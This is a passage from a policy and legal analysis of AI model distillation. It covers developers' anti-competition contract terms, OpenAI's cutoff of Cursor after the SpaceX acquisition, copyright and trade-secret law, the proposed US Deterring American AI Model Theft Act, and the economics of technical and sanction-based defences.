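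His proposal would not stop frontier models from improving, however. The second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then have to stop, and a third company could overtake it. The lead would change hands more often, which might prevent a concentration of power, but the least careful companies would get the same help as the rest.

The best defence of the asymmetry assumes that someone will advance the frontier whatever Anthropic does, so it is better for a careful company to lead. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a leading developer can work out safety practices under commercial pressure, show competitors and legislators that they are affordable, and speak about the dangers with more authority. To stay in front, Anthropic has to use its best tools. Giving the same tools to less careful rivals would reduce its lead and therefore these benefits.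 Anthropic can also monitor Claude more closely in its own offices than at another company, so the same research carries less risk there.

This defence is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies it restricts, which Anthropic judges for itself. Any developer that trusts its own safeguards could use the same argument against Anthropic. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to continue its research even if it becomes dangerous because, on this reasoning, stopping would always let a less careful developer take over.

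Outside checks could make the claim more credible, but the results so far are mixed. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which was informed by access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. It did not conclude that the risk was high. METR later tested Mythos 5 and thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

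## Contract terms against building competing models

AI developers had contract terms against building competing models well before Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier model development. These terms cover both distillation and engineering help, and they apply even when no classifier would detect a violation.

The table compares OpenAI's standard business agreement, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* for consumers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and Google's general terms. The OpenAI business clause comes from the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, has recorded a later version dated 1 January 2026.

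| Terms | What the customer may not do | How far the ban goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't share or sell them, and fine-tuning through OpenAI |
| OpenAI, European consumers | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Separately bans automated extraction of output |
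| Anthropic, commercial | Access the service to build a competing product or service, or help someone else do so | Anthropic can approve exceptions |
| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | Separately bans extracting or replicating its components |
| Google, general | Use AI-generated content to develop machine learning models | Applies whether or not the model competes |

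### What the words cover

Neither OpenAI's business agreement nor Anthropic's defines "compete", so the ban widens as either company adds products. A start-up whose model checked code for security flaws was hardly competing with OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI now sells that service. It is also unclear whether a model competes if its developer uses it only in-house. OpenAI's exemption for unshared classifiers suggests that it can, since otherwise there would be little to exempt. OpenAI's new usage policies are based on purpose instead, and cover material used to train a model intended as a substitute.

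"Develop" could mean much more than training on GPT's answers. If an engineer at a rival company has an OpenAI model fix the software that trains her company's model, the fixed code is output, and she has used it to develop a competing model. Read literally, the ban also covers comparing a new model's answers with GPT's to find the new model's weaknesses, which developers do routinely.

The definition of "output" matters most when a company trains on data it got from someone else. OpenAI defines a customer's output as what the service returns for input from the customer and the customer's users, and excludes answers generated for others. A company that trains on ChatGPT answers it found on a public website could argue that it used no output in the contract's sense. Anthropic instead restricts the purpose of access, so a customer who signs up to train a rival model breaks the terms before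 Claude has answered anything. But someone without an account who downloads other people's Claude transcripts hasn't accessed the service.

Both companies also assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the output, but the customer is still bound by a separate promise not to build a competitor.

### Three customers

A start-up might want to sort its clients' emails into complaints, refund requests and praise. It uses a large OpenAI model to label 50,000 emails, then trains a small classifier on the labels. OpenAI allows this if the start-up keeps the classifier to itself. If the start-up sells the classifier, the exemption no longer applies, but it breaks the rule only if the classifier competes with something OpenAI offers, which an email sorter probably doesn't.

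Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools for content categorisation and sentiment analysis but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which includes training on Claude's labels. The prohibition probably covers only competing models, since the contract goes no further. But the page also tells customers to get written permission before training any model, so a careful start-up would ask. With Google, the answer may depend on which product supplied the labels. The Gemini API terms would allow the classifier, while the general terms forbid it.

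A university group that publishes 100,000 model answers so that others can study the errors is in a better position, because publishing a dataset isn't developing a model. The group would need to use the API, since OpenAI's European consumer terms forbid automated extraction. It would also take a risk with Anthropic if it advertised the data for training chatbots, because that could count as helping a competitor. However, the group can't control how others use the data once it's published. In 2023 Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They limited Alpaca to non-commercial research, partly because of OpenAI's terms, but anyone could download the examples without having agreed to those terms.

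The hardest case is a company that sells a programming assistant, passes its users' requests to several developers' models and also trains its own model. Anthropic's terms forbid building a competing product as well as a competing model, and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the company needs Anthropic's approval even if it trains nothing. OpenAI's clause allows the company to sell the assistant but not to train on the output, which is difficult to keep out of the training data. Suppose a user accepts a suggestion from an OpenAI model, changes two lines and saves the file. The file now contains output, and the record of what the user kept shows which suggestions were good. A company that trains on its users' files and choices will learn from OpenAI's model unless it tracks where every line came from, and OpenAI can't check that tracking from outside.

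### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, is a company of this kind. OpenAI had been supplying it with models for nearly four years by April 2026, when Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI company xAI in February, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX exercised the option in June and said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for the past few months (Fortune, 2026). The sale closed on 14 August.

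Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted, but would not provide any future models, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that xAI's own terms are similar. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule.

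OpenAI's fear was reasonable, because the change of owner altered the risk. OpenAI's standard business agreement lets companies under common control with a customer use that customer's account. Cursor had a custom contract, which may differ on this point. Even if it does, data that Cursor collects could now reach a sister company that builds frontier models and has distilled OpenAI's models before. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether it first asked for a milder measure, such as an outside audit or a guarantee that Cursor would keep its data separate.

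OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal makes model access a way to compete and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Despite the cutoff, developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. If these developers' prompts and the models' answers also pass through Cursor's software, a dishonest owner could still collect them, though presumably far fewer than before.

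Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were in talks. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Anthropic, by contrast, promised more computing power for Claude within Cursor, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. As written, Anthropic's clause is stricter than OpenAI's, so the wording is a poor guide to whom a developer will refuse. Neither side seems to have announced the outcome of the talks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI went ahead on 12 November.

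### Anthropic's earlier cutoffs

Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025, when it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another programming tool. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through and a start-up called Cognition bought Windsurf instead. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access, although the product had hardly changed in the meantime.

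In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. OpenAI said that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute was about what the word "build" covers, and no court had to decide it.

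A month later Anthropic added an ownership limit to its general rules. It already refused to sell in China and some other countries, and it now also refused any company, wherever located, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic argued that a government could force such a company to hand over data, and that a parent company could use a foreign subsidiary to distil Claude. A fixed percentage is more predictable than OpenAI's judgement about Musk, but it ignores conduct. It excludes a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary even if that subsidiary has never copied anything, and it wouldn't have excluded SpaceX.

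### Copyright in model outputs

Developers rely on contracts partly because copyright probably gives them very little protection for their models' outputs. US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work created by an AI system alone can't be copyrighted. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that writing a prompt generally doesn't make the user the author either. So probably nobody owns the copyright in a typical answer from Claude, unless a person has substantially reworked it.

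Some countries grant copyright in AI outputs more readily. British law protects computer-generated works, and in 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in a picture he had made with an AI image generator. But the developer has usually assigned any copyright to the customer, so it can't sue that customer for infringement. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so where the law recognises such rights, Anthropic might keep them if a customer uses the outputs to copy its model.

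The closest US ruling shows how copyright could restrict training a competing product, if it applied. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on memos that a contractor had based on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Human editors wrote the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross's use was not fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission, partly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross appealed.

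### What a contract claim can reach

A company can enforce a contract that restricts the use of material not protected by copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court upheld licence terms that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc, although anyone may copy telephone listings. More recent decisions have been less favourable to companies seeking to enforce such terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed much of X's case against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts, because enforcing X's terms would in effect have created a private copyright system. Someone sued for distilling a model could make the same argument. The developer would answer that it is enforcing a promise not to build a competitor, which is different from a ban on copying text.

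A developer that sues over a breach may recover less than it lost. Suppose a customer paid Anthropic $2 million over a year and used the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap either side's liability at the past 12 months' fees, so Anthropic could recover at most $2 million, even if the competing model took $50 million of its business. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the competing-model clause, and lifts its similar cap for wilful misconduct, so a customer that deliberately distilled OpenAI's models would risk far higher damages.

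California law governs both contracts outside Europe. In April 2025, the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that parties can't limit damages for wilful injury but may limit them for a pure breach of contract. To recover more than the cap in its own contract, Anthropic would probably have to show that the customer also broke another legal duty, for instance by committing fraud with false identities.

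Both companies can also ask a court to order the customer to stop. Such an order comes too late if the customer already has the training data, unless it also covers the trained model.

Anthropic's terms require arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin for most disputes. This helps against a foreign company because China and more than 160 other countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. But Anthropic would first have to prove who its customer was. In the distillation campaigns of 2026, the customer often used a false name or a proxy service, and the evidence of the customer's real identity would be in another country.

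Anthropic's terms are even harder to enforce against a company that buys Claude transcripts from a data vendor. Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so the buyer hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic. Anthropic could sue the vendor if the vendor had an account. To win a claim against the buyer for inducing the breach, Anthropic would have to show that the buyer knew of the contract and intended the vendor to break it.

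### Trade secrets and competition law

Trade-secret law could fill some of these gaps, because it applies to people who never signed a contract. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It also applies to a buyer who had reason to know the secret was obtained improperly. It can extend to conduct abroad if part of the scheme took place in the United States.

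Hidden reasoning traces fit this description fairly well, since copiers have to trick the model to get them. Ordinary answers don't, because the developer sends them to anyone who pays and reverse engineering is a lawful way to learn a secret under the statute. Developers could still cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though the public could look up any single quote for free. A court might treat copying 20 million Claude answers the same way, but it would still need to know what the secret was, and "how Claude generally reasons" may be too vague.

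Competition law could in principle limit these clauses. A US company is usually free to choose its customers, and even a monopolist has a duty to deal with rivals only in rare cases. Cursor got about 95 per cent of its traffic from models other than OpenAI's, so it would struggle to show that it needed OpenAI's models. California law bars contracts that stop people from carrying on a business, but since *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) its courts have weighed the benefits and harms of such terms between companies instead of voiding them automatically. In Europe, a dominant company has wider duties. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that Google might have abused its position by keeping an electric-car charging app off Android Auto, a platform it had opened to other developers. These duties would apply to an AI company only if it were dominant, which is hard to establish when several developers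 sell comparable models. The legal risk would be much greater if developers agreed among themselves whom to refuse.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether distilling a commercial language model is unlawful. Developers have mostly preferred closing accounts to suing. Closing an account is quicker and doesn't require them to show a judge how they identify people who copy their models.

### The fairness objection

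Many people have little sympathy for AI companies that complain about copying, because those companies trained their own models on books, articles and code without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 per book. The judge had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. OpenAI's European consumer terms are similarly one-sided, since they let OpenAI train on a user's conversations unless the user opts out, but bar the user from training a competing model on them.

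The developers can reasonably reply that the two cases differ legally. A customer has agreed not to build a competitor, while an author whose book was used for training never made a contract with the developer. They can also argue that a model trained on novels doesn't replace any particular novel, but a model distilled from Claude is meant to replace Claude.

Many websites also had terms or machine-readable instructions against automated collection, which weakens the point about contracts. Google now forbids others from ignoring such instructions on its own pages. Authors also say that AI models replace their work. In another June 2025 case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence, but warned that training could often be unlawful if the resulting models flooded the market with competing books.

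Safety is a better answer to the objection. If a copied model helps someone attack a hospital, it doesn't matter how the original model's developer treated novelists. But Anthropic's clause addresses that concern poorly, because it lets a firm train a model with no safeguards as long as the model doesn't compete with Anthropic's.

### Open-weight licences

A developer can avoid most of these terms by training on the outputs of an open-weight model. The US AI developer Thinking Machines Lab reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model's outputs for some of its early training data. The model's licence determines whether this is allowed.

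DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and expressly allowed distillation. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, doesn't restrict outputs either. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. American licences have sometimes been stricter. Meta at first barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. It dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but the name of any model trained on those outputs must begin with "Llama". Google's original terms for its open Gemma models treated a model distilled from Gemma's outputs as a derivative, so Google's rules on use also applied to the distilled model.

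These licences are even harder to enforce than the contracts for closed models, because a developer can generate the training data on its own machines. They also can't settle claims by the developer of another model from which the licensed model was distilled. If a Chinese developer distilled Claude and then released its model under the MIT licence, Anthropic could still pursue that developer. But an American start-up that trained on the released model's answers would have made no promise to Anthropic about them, and might gain some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

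## The proposed US law on model theft and other government action

A contract doesn't bind someone who never signed it, and suing a company in China is slow. American developers have therefore asked their government for help. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to train on answers from OpenAI's models and of disguising how it accessed them. Two months later, Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It would have the government publicly name foreign companies that copy American models, and would allow the president to sanction them.

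### What the bill covers

The bill calls the forbidden conduct a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use false or unauthorised credentials
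- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop or improve another model.

Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their number and pattern, a focus on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Developers look for much the same signs, which can have innocent explanations. The bill sets no minimum number of queries.

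The bill exempts training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express permission. It protects only closed models with American owners, so it wouldn't penalise anyone for training on an open-weight model.

The bill also applies only to foreign people and companies. Its term "entity of concern" covers companies based in China or Russia, companies they control, and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A German company could therefore qualify by carrying out such an attack, but an American company that distils Claude in breach of contract could not. The bill would not cover xAI either, although Musk answered "partly" when asked in court in April 2026 whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

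The bill separately covers foreign services that knowingly supply accounts to users barred by a developer's location rules. A tool isn't covered merely because it hides a person's location for the sake of free expression.

### Three test cases

A Canadian start-up might sort its clients' emails with a small classifier trained on a larger model's labels. If the labels come from an OpenAI model and the start-up complies with OpenAI's contract, the bill's exemption applies. If they come from a product under Google's stricter general terms, the start-up might count as an attacker, though the government would still have to argue that the labels amount to extracted "capabilities".

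The start-up does the same harmless work in both cases, and only the contract differs. Maldonado (2026) supports the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but objects to its dependence on terms of service, which vary between companies and change frequently. A developer could expose more foreign customers to sanctions just by changing its terms.

An academic who only compares models should be safe under the bill. A professor in Toronto might send 20,000 questions to several models and publish their mistakes. An official could suspect her because her queries are numerous and repetitive, but she isn't trying to build or improve a model. If she then trains a small model on the answers to study distillation, and the models' terms forbid it, she meets the bill's definition, and the bill has no exemption for research.

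The bill would not cover an American who ran the same experiment in Michigan. Whether it would cover a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory is unclear, because the bill doesn't define "United States person". Some US sanctions rules count anyone physically in the country as a US person, while export rules generally count only citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees.

The definition works worst for second-hand conversation logs, such as the Claude conversations that Anthropic says SenseTime bought from a data vendor. All three conditions concern "querying", and a company that only buys logs hasn't queried anything. The government could argue that the buyer and the vendor extracted the capabilities together, especially if the vendor used false accounts, but this isn't in the text. The vendor would probably count as an illegal supplier of accounts if it also sold access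 to Claude in China, but probably not if it sold only logs.

The bill can therefore cover a harmless professor in Toronto but not a company that trains on a million copied answers. Maldonado would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities. This would protect the professor and the start-up, provided they used accounts in their own names. A definition CNAS proposed in June would also protect them, because it covers only work for foreign adversaries or for companies under those adversaries' jurisdiction or direction. Neither definition clearly covers the buyer of logs. Congress could address this by including companies that knowingly train on records someone else obtained through account fraud.

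### Penalties and progress in Congress

The bill would allow sanctions for distillation, but not fines or prison terms. It would give the State Department 180 days to assess who has carried out attacks, and require it to publish a list of recent attackers. The president could then freeze any property they have in the United States or that Americans hold for them, with exceptions for things such as food, medicine and humanitarian aid. Anyone who wilfully broke those sanctions, such as an American cloud company that knowingly kept serving a sanctioned developer, would face criminal penalties. Under the emergency powers law of 1977, the maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

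A committee of officials would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that may not receive certain exports without a licence. It could add affiliates at least half owned by an attacker. The required vote covers only attacks that take place after the government completes its assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 wouldn't trigger it. The vote is due 30 days after the assessment deadline, so if officials used all 180 days for the assessment, the vote would cover at most a month of new attacks. This limit matters less because Commerce can already list companies without the vote, and the president's power to freeze property extends to earlier attacks.

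The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) kept the definition of an attack but made Commerce, instead of the State Department, responsible for the assessment and the public list.

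Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Congress could still pass it as part of the annual defence bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter export controls to that bill. If H.R. 8283 doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, though the unanimous committee vote suggests that support for the bill doesn't depend on party.

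Congress also has a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST, the government's standards institute, would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. The definition alone wouldn't expose anyone to sanctions, so Congress could see how well it works before attaching penalties to it.

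### Accusations and the Entity List

Without waiting for Congress, the White House promised in its April memorandum on distillation to share information with American developers, work with them on defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the day after the memorandum to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

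In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, July 22, 2026). US agencies made a similar claim in their advisory, and in both cases Moonshot would have had little time to use Fable 5's answers. The accusation may rest on intelligence that the government can't publish, but without at least a summary of it, outsiders can't tell whether the official meant Fable in particular or Claude in general.

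China rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures, which it has ways to carry out. During a trade dispute with the United States in 2025, for instance, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If the United States punishes Moonshot, China's response could therefore also hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

The most common proposal is to use the Entity List. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the House China committee wanted the Commerce Department to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the list, and the Justice Department to consider prosecutions. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies can get around chip export controls by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that sanctions would close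 this loophole. Distillation only partly gets around the controls, because a company that follows it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, as Zhipu appears to have done, still needs many chips.

Listing a company would punish it by making chips and other American technology harder to buy, but wouldn't stop it from querying Claude through a false account. Past listings give little reason to expect much deterrence. The United States listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and Anthropic says both later trained on Claude's answers or bought records of them. But a company already on the list has little more to lose by copying, so a threat to list Moonshot might work better.

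The Commerce Department does not appear to have listed any company over distillation. In November it listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but because of concerns that the unit might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied diverting any chips.

### Sharing information between developers

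OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in the spring of 2026, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. A proxy network banned by Anthropic can send the same traffic to OpenAI the next day, but OpenAI can recognise the network much sooner if Anthropic shares the payment details and internet addresses behind the accounts.

Just Security cites a report that the companies share little information because they don't know what current guidance on competition law allows. Just Security argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be lawful, and asks the government to confirm this, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. The Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks have sponsored an amendment to the Senate's defence bill on collaboration on AI security risks. The text, printed in the Congressional Record, borrows its definition of antitrust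 law from the cybersecurity act of 2015, which suggests the sponsors want a similar legal protection.

Any such protection should cover sharing evidence but not making joint decisions about customers. If three competitors agree to refuse the same start-up, they may remove a future rival from the market. Sharing evidence can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flags a university for sending thousands of similar questions, the university might also lose access to GPT and Gemini without learning where the suspicion came from. Each company should therefore investigate before acting on another's report and give the customer a way to appeal.

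Toner told the Senate that efforts against distillation should focus on measures that also help with other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. Sharing this intelligence could also help catch hackers who use Claude to break into companies. She also warned that developers must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that governments and the public need to understand AI's risks.

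### Whether technical defences are enough

*Countering Model Distillation*, published by the research organisation RAND on 2 September 2026, argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to deter distillation. These defences can make copying more expensive or the resulting models worse, but a company will still copy if it gains more than it spends. RAND concludes that broader policy tools may be necessary.

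A simple calculation shows how this could happen. A company has a financial reason to distil if

value of the data − cost of collecting it − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

is greater than zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data are worth $200 million to a Chinese developer and cost $5 million to collect, and that nobody punishes it. If a defence removes 90 per cent of the data and their value falls in proportion, the developer still gets $20 million of value for $5 million. If the defence removes 99 per cent, the remaining data are worth only $2 million, and copying loses money.

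Anthropic's claimed reduction of 90 to 99 per cent covers both outcomes. But the value of the data probably falls by less than the amount of data, because a student model often learns more from the first examples than from later ones. If the remaining 1 per cent of the data kept 10 per cent of the value, copying would still be worthwhile.

A 30 per cent chance of sanctions costing the developer $100 million would reduce its expected profit from copying by $30 million. Without technical defences, copying would still earn it $165 million on average, so the threat of sanctions would do little to deter it. With a defence that reduces the data's value to $20 million, copying would lose $15 million on average. In this example, the 90 per cent defence and the sanctions deter copying only when combined. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* similarly argues that industry defences are necessary but cannot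 impose the costs that would change a copier's incentives.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their main results in October and November, after RAND's paper. They count a defence as successful if copiers get much less hidden reasoning and few honest customers are blocked. Their results don't measure whether companies still find distillation worth attempting, which would be the test of success on RAND's argument.

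OpenAI still acts against large numbers of accounts every week, so attempts continue. That supports RAND's point about deterrence, but it doesn't show that the defences have failed. Spammers still send billions of messages, even though filters catch nearly all of them, because sending another one costs almost nothing. Developers have likewise solved most of the problem if copiers keep trying but get almost nothing useful.

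Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve, so more groups have a reason to acquire it. If companies can build a capability cheaply themselves, they might have less incentive to distil it from another company's model. But dangerous capabilities would still spread, and neither anti-distillation filters nor sanctions for distillation would prevent that.

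### The case against the bill

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a badly designed law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, or stop American developers from distilling while foreign ones do so freely. H.R. 8283 does neither directly, because it targets foreigners and its criminal penalties concern sanctions. But it could still discourage research. For example, a Canadian university that depends on American cloud services might forbid a legitimate experiment to avoid a small chance of being publicly listed as an attacker. Maldonado wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Supporters could accept this without giving up much, since they say their target is industrial-scale copying.

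Sanctions could also hurt small American companies that have copied nothing. Just Security acknowledges that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use its open-weight models. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) expects the costs to private companies to be small, because the bill would affect few people or entities. But sanctioning even one company could affect many others if that company is Alibaba, whose Qwen models are widely used. A large firm can hire lawyers or replace the model, but a start-up with five employees might find it easier to pay OpenAI or Anthropic to use their models.

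This strengthens the objection that the bill would entrench the leading developers. They write the terms that help define an attack, supply much of the evidence, and gain customers if the government sanctions a cheaper competitor. The bill also forbids officials from publishing a developer's confidential information without its permission. An accused company might then be unable to answer the evidence against it. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name on the list.

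Supporters reply that the present situation is worse, because the public must rely mainly on what developers choose to disclose. Just Security argues that the required assessment would create a more consistent record and could show how much each Chinese company depends on distillation. The assessment would be useful even if no sanctions followed, provided officials tested the developers' claims instead of repeating them. Just Security also suggests licences and transition periods to protect American businesses from sudden disruption.

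The bill's reach abroad is harder to improve. A Chinese developer with no American property and few American suppliers has little to fear from sanctions. If it has already released a distilled model's weights, other companies can learn from them without using Claude. Hansen argues that even a delay is valuable, because it gives American developers more time to make their models safe. This assumes that they would use the time for safety work and not just to extend their lead.

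Just Security sees the president's freedom to decide as an advantage, because he could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped copying and could prove it. It would be hard to get proof from a company that can use proxies or buy logs. The threat of sanctions also has to be believable, and by the end of November the government had apparently imposed none on any Chinese company for distillation, although in June it had restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch.
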